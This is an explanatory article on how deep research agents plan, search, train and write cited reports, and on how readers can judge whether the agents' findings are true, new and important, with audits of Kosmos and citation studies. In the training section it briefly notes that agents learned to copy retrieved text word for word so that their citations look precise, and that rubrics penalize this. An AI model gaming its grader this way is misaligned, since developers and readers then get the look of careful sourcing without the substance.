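# Deep research agents and how to judge whether their findings are new

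## How a deep research agent produces a report

A deep research agent is an AI system that works for minutes or hours on one question. It plans, searches the web and the scientific literature, reads what it finds, sometimes analyses data, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched a product called deep research in February 2025. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised that the product would do in "tens of minutes" what takes a person many hours, using hundreds of online sources. Google, Anthropic and Perplexity sell comparable systems, and other groups have built versions for laboratory science.

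Later that month, OpenAI wrote in a safety document, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that the system can also "present new insights with citations". This claim is harder to check, because a true and important new finding can look much the same in a report as a restatement of old knowledge. Both are written as confident sentences with a source attached. The first step in telling them apart is to understand how the agent produces those sentences.

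### Language models, harnesses and search tools

Every deep research agent is built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Further training makes it follow instructions. What it has learned stops at the date its training data ends. It can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and anything outside that window has no effect on the next token.

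A language model alone only produces text. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as something that acts, observes the effect of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt. They build one by combining a language model with a harness, which is ordinary computer code wrapped around the model. The model "decides to search" by generating a line that the harness recognises as a search command. The harness then runs the search and pastes the results into the context window, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats, with no person steering it, until the model generates a final answer.

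The harness can affect performance a good deal. In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.5% inside the company's deep research product and 59.8% with plain web search and a code tool. The size of the gap deserves some caution because Perplexity tested its own product on tasks sampled from its own users.

Commercial companies publish little about their search tools, but Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) released all the code for theirs in *DR Tulu*. At each step, their model chooses to think, call a tool, answer, or cite. It has a web search that returns short snippets, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a paper search that returns paragraphs from scientific articles. The trained agent used the paper search 90% of the time on a benchmark of scientific questions, while on general questions it used web search and browsing about 55% of the time.

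None of these tools searches the whole literature. A search engine ranks the documents in its own index by how closely they match the query and returns only the top few. The model may never see a paper that uses different vocabulary or sits behind a paywall. Such gaps make a summary of what is already known somewhat less complete, but they can also lead the agent to call a finding new when a paper it missed had already reported it.

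### One run, from question to report

Suppose a user asks a deep research agent whether slowing wind turbines at night protects bats. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides a run like this into interaction, investigation and synthesis.

The agent first interacts with the user because the question is vague. It doesn't specify a region, or whether it concerns bat deaths or the size of bat populations. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions about such details and then shows a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can also restrict the search to chosen websites and interrupt the run later to change its focus. For the bat question, the plan might list field trials, the amount of electricity lost, and points on which researchers disagree. The model writes this plan, which shapes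 the report because the agent may never search for a sub-question that the plan omits.

The agent then searches with a broad query, opens the promising results from a page of snippets, and takes notes on details such as the trial, the number of turbines, and the drop in deaths. It uses these notes to choose the next query. If every source so far counts carcasses under the turbines but the user asked about populations, the agent next searches for population studies. This repeated searching distinguishes an agent from older systems, which searched once and answered from whatever came back. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that an agent often makes hundreds of searches in a single rollout, which is one run on one assigned task, from instruction to result.

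Some systems divide the work among several agents. The Decoder, in *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, describes a lead agent that analyses the question, plans a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's reason for the design, which is that search is a form of compression. Each sub-agent explores one aspect of the question in its own context window and passes only the most important material back to the lead agent.

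In the final step, synthesis, the model drafts the report from its notes and whatever source text is still in its context window. In DR Tulu, the model generates citations as it writes, each tied to a particular snippet. Anthropic's system instead uses a separate citation agent, which goes through the findings afterwards and looks for sources to attach. Because this agent is matching sources to finished sentences, it may cite a source that the sentence did not come from. Shao and colleagues point out that commercial systems also tend to link to a whole page rather than a passage, so the reader has to search for the relevant lines.

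The reports can be long. Fan and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems in 2025. OpenAI's averaged about 6,900 tokens, or some 5,000 words, and contained 109 pairs of a claim and a cited source. Google's averaged 9,200 tokens and 78 pairs, and Perplexity's averaged 1,200 tokens and 25 pairs. At three minutes per pair, a reader would need more than five hours to check an average OpenAI report.

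### How developers train the agents

A language model needs more than a search tool to be a good researcher. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks that require long answers. It averaged 36.5 points out of 100 with a single simple retrieval step, but only 31.9 with the full set of search tools and no extra training. Training it on 16,000 worked examples generated by GPT-5, a larger model, raised the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.6.

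In reinforcement learning, the model produces several rollouts for the same question, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the network to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rollouts are easiest to score when the question has a short answer that a program can check, such as a name or a date that takes many searches to find. OpenAI trained its first deep research model on a mix of such questions and more open-ended tasks, which a second model graded against rubrics.

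The open-ended tasks are included because a report has no single right answer to compare it with. Most open agents had trained only on short questions, and this showed in their scores. For example, Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 50.0 on the same four benchmarks, although it is almost four times the size of DR Tulu.

A rubric is a list of points against which a grader scores a report. In DR Tulu each point k has a weight w_k, and an automatic judge, itself a language model, gives the report a mark J_k of 0, 0.5 or 1 on that point. The score is

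S = (w_1·J_1 + w_2·J_2 + … + w_K·J_K) / (sum of the positive weights).

For example, a report might be scored on two desirable points, with weights 3 and 2, and one fault, with weight −1. If it fully covers the first point and half covers the second, but commits the fault, it scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

Shao and colleagues have a language model write the rubric as well. The model is first given documents from a search on the question. During training, it is also given the agent's rollouts side by side, and it adds criteria that distinguish good rollouts from bad ones. Criteria on which every rollout gets the same score are dropped. Negative criteria penalize tricks the agent has learned, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations look very precise.

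The rubric score does not measure whether a statement is new to the literature. A point gets into the rubric because it turned up in a search or in one of the rollouts. These points are meant to capture "new" knowledge, but only in the sense of new to the rubric. A correct idea that no retrieved document supports cannot reliably earn credit. Training of this kind pushes an agent towards complete, well-cited accounts of what its sources already contain. We can only guess whether the training of commercial agents has the same effect, because their makers disclose much less about their rubrics.

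The cost of searching has limited how far developers can take this training. Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a local collection of pages that an agent would likely look for. Search fees over three training environments fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the waiting time per rollout from 186 seconds to 0.8. Agents trained on the local collection did as well on the live web as agents trained there. A weaker search engine during training produced a better agent, apparently because the agent had to keep searching.

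### Why long runs lose coherence

More searching tends to give better results. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published designs, reports that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts. But an agent can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists a maximum input of 1,048,576 tokens, which would hold about a hundred scientific papers if each took up roughly 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to external storage at the start because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan.

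The usual remedy is to summarise and carry the summary forward. A summary leaves out details, perhaps including the sample size or a caveat that would have changed the conclusion, and later steps can't recover them unless the agent reopens the source. A misreading in the early notes is worse, because every later step builds on it.

Better storage does not solve the whole problem either. In *Kosmos*, the announcement of a system designed for very long runs, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) report that longer runs are more likely to go down a "rabbit hole" after a spurious correlation or another unpromising lead. They expect that at some length the value of a run might start to fall.

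### Literature agents and hypothesis agents

The products described so far are literature agents, whose main job is to search and summarise. The boundary is loose, since OpenAI's agent has been able to run code from the start. Their makers replace the models inside them every few months but keep the product names. OpenAI's agent ran on o3 and o4-mini until February 2026, when the company moved it to GPT-5.2, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. It now uses OpenAI's latest models by default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the company extended deep research to ChatGPT Work, its environment for longer tasks, and Codex, its environment for programming, on September 9, six days after it introduced GPT-6 Astra.

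*Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two versions of Google's agent in April, built on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Research is quicker and cheaper, while Deep Research Max uses more computation on repeated rounds of searching and refining, for jobs that can run overnight. Perplexity's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus in early 2026. That February, the company launched Computer, a cloud system that Fortune (2026) described as distributing the parts of a task among 19 models. In June, Perplexity moved Deep Research into Computer, with more than 20 models, according to The Daily Pac's *Perplexity Moves Deep Research Into Computer* (2026). Anthropic's Research feature uses the lead agent and sub-agents described above. A published test of "OpenAI Deep Research" from 2025 is therefore a test of o3, and is little guide to what a subscriber gets today.

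Hypothesis agents produce a ranked list of research ideas rather than a report. The best-known example is Google's AI co-scientist, from February 2025. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent generates hypotheses from the literature, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. The surviving ideas enter a tournament in which a language model compares two at a time and picks a winner. For the stronger pairings, it does this through a simulated debate. Other agents combine and rewrite the leading ideas, and collect recurring criticisms for use in the next round.

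The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If ideas A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means about 76%. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. After many matches the ratings summarise which ideas the language model tends to prefer. They contain no experimental evidence, because the co-scientist does not perform or analyse experiments, according to the *Kosmos* technical report (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). A tournament also produces a winner when every idea is wrong or the best one is already well known. Google and its partners had to test ideas in the laboratory to find out whether they were right.

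### Kosmos, an agent that analyses data

Analysis agents read the literature too, but they also run code on a dataset, so they can produce results that appear in no publication. Kosmos is the main example. Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse, released it in November 2025 at $200 a run.

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. The system then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks in parallel, some for a data analysis agent and some for a literature search agent. When the tasks finish, Kosmos summarizes their outputs in a structured record of the run's findings, which its makers call a world model. It then queries this record to propose tasks for the next cycle. Because the world model keeps these summaries, no single context window has to hold the whole run.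 For example, an analysis in cycle 12 can build on a paper from cycle 3 because the world model contains a summary of that paper.

An average run has 166 data-analysis rollouts, which execute about 42,000 lines of code (roughly 250 each), and 36 literature rollouts, which read 1,500 papers (roughly 40 each). No single rollout is enormous, but an unusual number of them serve one objective.

One run in the technical report illustrates these cycles. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of cooled and uncooled mice and had to find metabolic changes that might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. It checked that the groups were balanced, rescaled the data, and tested which molecules differed. The largest differences clustered in nucleotide metabolism, the chemistry of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw ingredients had decreased and the finished products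 had increased, which suggested that the cells were recycling old material. A literature rollout found papers describing such recycling as an energy-saving response to cold and lack of oxygen. Kosmos then tested whether the cells were instead making new nucleotides from scratch, found no strong correlation to support this, and ruled it out.

At the end of a run, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, a file that contains analysis code and its output, so a reader can rerun the analysis. Each discovery comes with about 25 claims, which rest on eight or nine rollouts. Three or four discoveries therefore draw on at most 36 of about 200 rollouts, and the reader never sees most of what the agent tried. If 166 analyses each tested one effect that did not exist, at the usual 5% threshold, about eight would come out "significant" by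 chance. A report built from the most striking results could easily include some of these false positives, even if their notebooks contained no errors.

People still influence the outcome. In one of the seven runs that Edison Scientific presents as discoveries, the team let Kosmos work for 35 cycles but found the reports from cycle 8 more cohesive. They wrote new titles and summaries by hand and had the system generate the final report from those. What Kosmos finds also depends on how people word the objective and prepare the data. Two runs on the same objective may lead to different discoveries, and Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several times for that reason.

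### Where a citation stops helping

Edison Scientific emphasizes that a reader can trace every claim in a Kosmos report to its origin. This is an advantage over a chatbot's unsourced claim because it gives the reader somewhere to start checking. But the cited paper may be wrong, or may not support the sentence that cites it. In the 2025 reports that Fan and colleagues collected, an automatic judge found that the source fully supported the claim in 55% to 71% of the pairs it checked, depending on the company.

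A notebook can also mislead in a less obvious way, when it runs without error on data that cannot answer the question. In the mouse run, the dataset held the levels of molecules at one moment, but telling recycling from new production requires measuring how fast material flows through each pathway. Mitchener and colleagues therefore do not treat the analysis that ruled out new production as definitive, although anyone can rerun every step of it.

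Interpretation statements, which draw a conclusion from several results, are harder still to trace. Each result may have a sound citation while the step that joins them has none, because the agent supplied it. That step is a likely place for any new idea in a report, and Kosmos is least reliable there. Expert evaluators found 79.4% of all its statements accurate, but only 57.9% of its interpretation statements.

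Citations are even less useful for judging novelty. If a cited paper fully supports a claim, the claim was already in that paper. A citation to a notebook shows which code produced a number, but not whether another group has already published it. Mitchener and colleagues concede that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, and that identifying the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time. Someone has to search earlier work for the claim, and if they find nothing, either nobody has published it or they searched in the wrong place.

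## What counts as a new insight, and why it is hard to recognise

A claim in a report is a new insight if it is true, new to the published literature, and important enough to change what an expert thinks or does. Many claims meet only two of these conditions.

Suppose an agent writes in a report that slowing wind turbines at night reduces bat deaths. If field trials have already shown this, the claim is true and important but not new. The agent also writes that bat populations recover fully within two years of the change. Nobody has published that, and wind farm operators would want to know it, but it is false. Finally, the agent writes that trials from odd-numbered years covered slightly more turbines than trials from even-numbered years. This could easily be both true and new, but it is unimportant, so nobody has had a reason to check.

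Some findings in software security are true and new but minor. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, covers cURL, a common tool for transferring data. cURL's developers disclosed 36 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, up from nine in all of 2025. Fifteen of the 36 showed some sign of AI involvement. Twelve of those 15 were rated Low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

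The further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who work on software that looks for hypotheses in scientific papers, give the example that if the steroid dexamethasone helps COVID-19 patients, similar steroids may help too. This is so obvious that few researchers would find it interesting. An agent that avoids errors by staying close to its sources will therefore tend to report little that is new.

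Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, use a formula for something close to these conditions. They score the creativity of an AI-generated research method as

(1 − p) · u · (1 − v),

where p is the probability that the same system would produce the idea again, u is how well the method works in a test, and v is how strongly existing knowledge already suggested that it would work. With p = 0.1, u = 0.5 and v = 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Because the terms multiply, a method that fails completely scores zero, however original it is. The first term doesn't measure novelty in the usual sense, as Xu and colleagues point out. It measures how rarely the system comes up with an idea, and a system might rarely come up with something that is in every textbook.

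### Four senses of "new"

When people call an agent's claim new, they may mean that it does not appear in the sources the agent cited, in the model's training data, or in the published literature, or that the reader did not already know it.

A claim is new relative to the cited sources if none of them contains it. A reader can check this by reading them, but the check does not show how the agent arrived at the claim. The agent may have drawn a sound inference that goes beyond its sources, misread one of them, or repeated something from its training without citing it.

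Whether a claim was absent from the training data matters to people who want to know whether a model worked it out or remembered it. In a forum question from February 2025, Abram Demski cites an experiment in which researchers gave a language model extra training on only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris. The extra training data did not contain that statement, so the model had inferred it, although anyone with a map could have done the same.

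Outsiders can rarely check whether a finding was already in a commercial model's training data. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that nobody can verify the novelty of a model's findings while its training data is secret and unsearchable, so claims of AI-derived science are not refutable and therefore not rigorous scientific claims. This is a strong objection to claims about how a model reached an idea. It is weaker against claims that a result adds to science, because specialists can search the literature for the result without access to the training data.

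An insight counts as new if it is new to the published literature. Being new to the model's training data is not enough, because a paper that came out last week is new to the model but already part of the literature. One earlier paper containing the insight is enough to refute a claim that it is new, while a search that finds no such paper only makes the claim more likely.

Finally, a claim may be new only to the reader. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a similar distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that nobody in history has had before. Someone who knows little about bats will find most of a good report on bats new. An expert's surprise is better evidence that a claim is new, though experts have not read everything in their field.

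### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known argument that a report can contain a discovery even if every fact in it comes from the literature. He used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for findings and conclusions that exist in published work but that nobody is aware of. Smalheiser and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Perhaps nobody alive has read a certain paper in an obscure journal. One paper may propose a hypothesis that another has already tested, but nobody knows both papers. Or several doctors may each have published a single odd case, and nobody has compared the cases.

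Swanson's main example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes the steps. Swanson searched the papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Swanson therefore searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed before.

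The general pattern is that A affects B, and B affects C, so A may affect C. Here A is fish oil, B is the condition of the blood, and C is Raynaud's. Swanson could cite papers for both links but none for the conclusion, because the two groups of researchers did not draw on each other's work. The conclusion still had to be tested on patients, since fish oil might change the blood too little to matter, or viscous blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause.

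In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. The median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, benefited, but those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not. The researchers could no longer induce an attack in five of the 11 patients with the primary form who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil.

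In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for the method. That is fair, but the trial was small and supported only part of the hypothesis. It also tested only whether fish oil helps, not whether it helps through the mechanism Swanson had proposed. In their abstract, the researchers justify trying fish oil by a different effect, that it improves how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood.

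Even so, the example shows that a claim can be new to the literature even when all its parts are old. An agent that reads 1,500 papers in a night could find many such links, but there are far too many of them. If a substance affects 100 things, and each of those affects 100 others, there are up to 10,000 candidate conclusions about that one substance. Smalheiser and colleagues call the potential number of such conclusions in the literature "astronomical". They count only about 25 specific hypotheses that Swanson's group and a few others published, and experiments have confirmed some of these.

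### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Swanson's link is an example of one of them, combination, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.

Exploration means searching for something nobody has found in a space whose rules everyone accepts. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, did this in mathematics with cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. A language model generated millions of programs, and a few of them constructed a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. People could appreciate the result without changing the definition of a cap set.

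Transformation changes the rules themselves, so people can have ideas that made no sense before. For example, mathematicians created new geometries when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

These kinds do not rank discoveries by importance. A new combination of known drugs could save thousands of lives, and a radical new framework may turn out to be useless. But the kinds differ in how easily anyone can check them. A reader can test each link in a combination, and a computer can sometimes confirm that an exploration obeyed the rules. A transformation may have no agreed rules to check it against, and its value may become clear only years later, after others have built on it.

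### Why plausible text deserves suspicion

Because language models learn from a great many scientific papers, they can write sentences that read like findings even when nothing has been found. Precise terms, proposed mechanisms and careful qualifications used to be modest evidence that a writer knew the subject, because they were hard to fake. A model can easily add all of them to a false claim. The danger is greatest in interpretation statements, the least reliable part of the Kosmos reports.

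An old idea can also look new because its wording is unfamiliar. Suppose the bat report introduces a quantity called "nocturnal curtailment elasticity" and claims that it varies between species. This means that slowing turbines at night saves more of some species than of others, which biologists may have reported for years in different terms. A search for the new phrase finds nothing, even if that earlier work exists, so it helps to restate the claim as plainly as possible and search for that version instead.

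A person who has developed an idea with a chatbot is poorly placed to judge it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a forum post for people in this position, recommends submitting the work to a model from a fresh account with no memory of earlier conversations. It suggests a prompt that has the model assess the work's validity and novelty separately, and tells readers to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. But the answer still comes from a language model, which may rate the work highly for the same reasons the user did.

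None of this proves that a given claim is false. Demski argues that to predict text well, a model may have to combine scattered information into a picture of the world, and that this picture could contain things nobody has written down. The Paris experiment gives this some support, although Demski concedes that it was artificial because people already knew the answer.

### The debate over whether models had produced any insight

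Demski was responding to Cole Wyeth's claim that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Demski asked for counterexamples and offered one. A chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work had asked a language model for help. The model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change to the setup, which fixed the problem. The chemist assumed that the model had picked up the idea online, but couldn't find it anywhere, even knowing what to look for. Demski had heard the story "through the grapevine" and drew only a weak conclusion from it.

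Each example that other people suggested was open to doubt on at least one condition. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz praised an idea for cancer treatment from OpenAI's o1-pro, but nobody in the discussion knew whether it worked, and one participant warned that Unutmaz was an enthusiastic early tester of OpenAI's models. The FunSearch result was correct and new, but even the person who suggested it as an example did not think the problem hugely important. In a mathematics paper, Ghrist, Gould and Lopez credited language models with a conjecture and with a more elegant proof than their own. Sceptics replied that the humans had proved the result first and that it might not have been new.

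The same paper discussed who deserves credit. The models had also written many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians had picked out the good one. One participant argued that people also generate half-baked ideas and reject most of them, but in their own heads. If a model generates the ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, the insight belongs to both. Observers who credit only the person until the model can do everything alone will think that its ability appeared suddenly.

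People outside the forum disagreed just as widely. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in April 2025 that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from the company's latest models. That same month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models, despite all they had memorised, had not made "a single new discovery" that Patel knew of. The essayist Gwern, in *ai daydreaming*, found it puzzling that models could come so close to insight when given the right hints, yet not reach it. Gwern suggested this might be because a model stops learning once its training ends.

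Wyeth said that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. AI systems have since settled several such conjectures, so "precisely zero" is no longer tenable. On five well-known lists of open problems, METR counted three that people had solved with AI by mid-August 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample.

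People now argue more about what kind of insight these results represent. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Both kinds of result can matter. The counterexamples include an OpenAI model's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. New applications of known techniques resemble Swanson's discovery, which came from connecting known findings that specialists had not connected. In Boden's terms, the complaint is that AI had combined and explored but not transformed anything.

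It is harder to say how much has changed outside mathematics. By August 2026, METR had found a sharp acceleration in public discoveries of software vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in improvements to algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. It also notes that most physicists, chemists and biologists judge one another's work on qualitative grounds. Fields that measure progress with a single number tend to be those where results are easy to check, and a report on bats or cancer drugs usually has no such number.

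### Why most approved claims can be wrong

When real insights are rare, even a good judge will be wrong about most of the claims it approves. Suppose agents produce 1,000 claims that look like new insights, and 50 of them (5%) really are. A judge that is right 80% of the time, both on the real insights and on the rest, approves 40 of the 50 real ones, but also 190 of the other 950. Of the 230 approved claims, only 40, or about 17%, are real insights.

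More generally, let b be the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are real insights. If the judge approves a fraction s of the real ones and a fraction f of the others, the real share of the approved claims is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

The result depends heavily on b:

| Base rate of real insights | Real share of approvals, judge right 80% of the time | Real share of approvals, judge right 95% of the time |
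|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 16% |
| 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |

Nobody has measured the 5%, but the share could easily be that low because a claim must be true, new and important. Experts found that 58% of Kosmos's interpretation statements were true. If 30% of those were new, and 30% of the new ones were important, about 5% of the statements would meet all three conditions. Both 30% figures are assumptions, and the 58% comes from a study of a single system.

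When few claims are real insights, rejecting more of the others improves a judge's results far more than catching more of the real ones. If the judge in the example caught all 50 real insights but still approved 20% of the rest, the share of approved claims that are real insights would rise only from 17% to 21%. If it still caught 40 but approved only 5% of the rest, that share would rise to 46%. This is one reason to search for earlier work, since a single old paper can rule out a claim for good.

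A second judge with the same accuracy would also raise the share to 46%, and a third to 77%, if the judges' errors were independent and all of them had to approve. But two experts may be persuaded by the same confident phrasing, and two language models may have the same gaps in their knowledge. A literature search, a fresh dataset and a laboratory experiment are more likely to fail on different claims, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

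A good enough check can separate real findings from false ones even when real ones are very rare. Only a few of the millions of programs FunSearch generated produced the 512-point set, but a computer could confirm that no three of its points were in a line, so nobody mistook the failures for discoveries.

Announcements of AI discoveries often leave out the base rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. *The Refutability Gap* makes the same criticism of AI research on reasoning, where leaving out failed attempts can make models look more capable than they are. The omission matters much more for ideas that an expert can judge only by reading them than for checked proofs, which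 are correct however many other attempts failed. With such ideas, the best ten of 20 may look as impressive on the page as the best ten of 5,000.

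## Expert audits of reports, claim by claim

A new insight has to be true, novel and important, and truth is the condition people can check most directly. In a claim-by-claim audit, auditors split a report into separate claims, have specialists check each one, and calculate the percentage judged true. That percentage depends on choices the auditors make before checking starts.

Suppose a report contains the sentence "Slowing turbines at night halved bat deaths in three trials and reduced annual output by less than 1%." An auditor could score this as one claim or as three: the drop in deaths, the number of trials and the lost output. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being right, scoring them separately gives an average accuracy of 90%, while scoring the sentence as one claim gives only 73%. Auditors must also decide whether to check a claim against the source it cites or against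 the wider literature.

### The Kosmos audit

Edison Scientific audited its own system, Kosmos, in 2025. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements into data analysis, literature and interpretation, and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported, refuted or unsure.

Evaluators checked each type of statement differently. For data analysis statements, they received the dataset and tried to reproduce the result with new code. The numbers did not have to match exactly if the central idea held. For literature statements, they looked for papers that supported or contradicted the statement. For interpretation statements, they judged whether the statement was a reasonable inference from the report and a summary of the relevant results.

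Evaluators could read the report for context, but they did not see the code or papers behind the statements. This was a stricter check than rerunning Kosmos's notebooks, which would have reproduced any mistakes in them. In one case, an evaluator could not reproduce a strong correlation and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some mice.

The team reviewed every "unsure" answer. If the statement was the problem, they clarified it or supplied missing information, then asked the evaluator for a final verdict. Some statements may therefore have been easier to assess in the audit than in the original reports.

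| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages for the three types, but these counts match all the percentages and add up to 102. The Wilson intervals, calculated from the counts, show roughly which true rates are compatible with each result. There are only 19 interpretation statements, so changing one verdict would move the score by about five points, and the true rate could be anywhere from little more than a third to over three quarters.

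The gap between interpretation and the other types is probably real. If all types were equally reliable, a gap this large would appear by chance in only about one in 50 audits. However, that calculation treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report can share a mistake. Three reports are also a small sample of what Kosmos can produce. Edison published an unflattering figure for interpretation, but it also chose the reports, wrote the instructions and handled the unsure answers, so an outside group might have arrived at different numbers.

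### Why interpretation does worst

One of the refuted statements came from the study of cooled mice. Polyunsaturated forms made up 31.0% of one type of membrane fat in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had received the same brain stimulation but stayed warm, a statistically significant difference. Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift" and presented it as a way the brain adapts its membranes to cold. The evaluator was not convinced that one percentage point was enough to preserve membrane function. The untreated mice, at 30.6%, also fell between the two groups, which made the proposed mechanism less likely.

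Mitchener and colleagues think this kind of mistake explains much of the low score. Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and evaluators noticed that its claims were often too strong. A significance test measures how surprising a difference would be if there were no real effect, so a significant difference can still be too small to matter.

Even 57.9% may be too high, because evaluators were told to assume that the summary of results was correct. The score therefore measures whether conclusions follow from the results, not whether they are true. If each conclusion rested on one data analysis result, those results were right 85.5% of the time, and errors were independent, only about 49% of conclusions would be both reasonable and based on a correct result. With two such results per conclusion, the figure would be 42%.

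Literature agents also have trouble combining material. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three open-source multi-agent systems by comparing sampled sentences from each component with the text it had received. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In AI-Q, an Nvidia system, a component that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

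Mistakes here include missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. The lead agent, which writes AI-Q's final report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in that report. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. The judge was a language model whose labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 test sentences. The rates are therefore approximate, but the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference between 15% and 62%.

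### Whether the cited sources support the claims

A citation can fail because its source does not exist or because the source does not support the sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates these failures. The second is much harder to notice because, while a dead link is obvious, a working link to a relevant page looks like good evidence until someone reads the page.

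The second failure is now much more common in the strongest models. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, each with the same kind of search agent, on 130 research questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A language model made these judgments after the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

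Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. When GPT-5.4 could make only two, sources supported 79% of its cited claims. With 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The BrowseComp results suggested that more searching helps agents find obscure facts, but these agents also became worse at matching facts to sources as they searched more. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to distinguish between so many passages.

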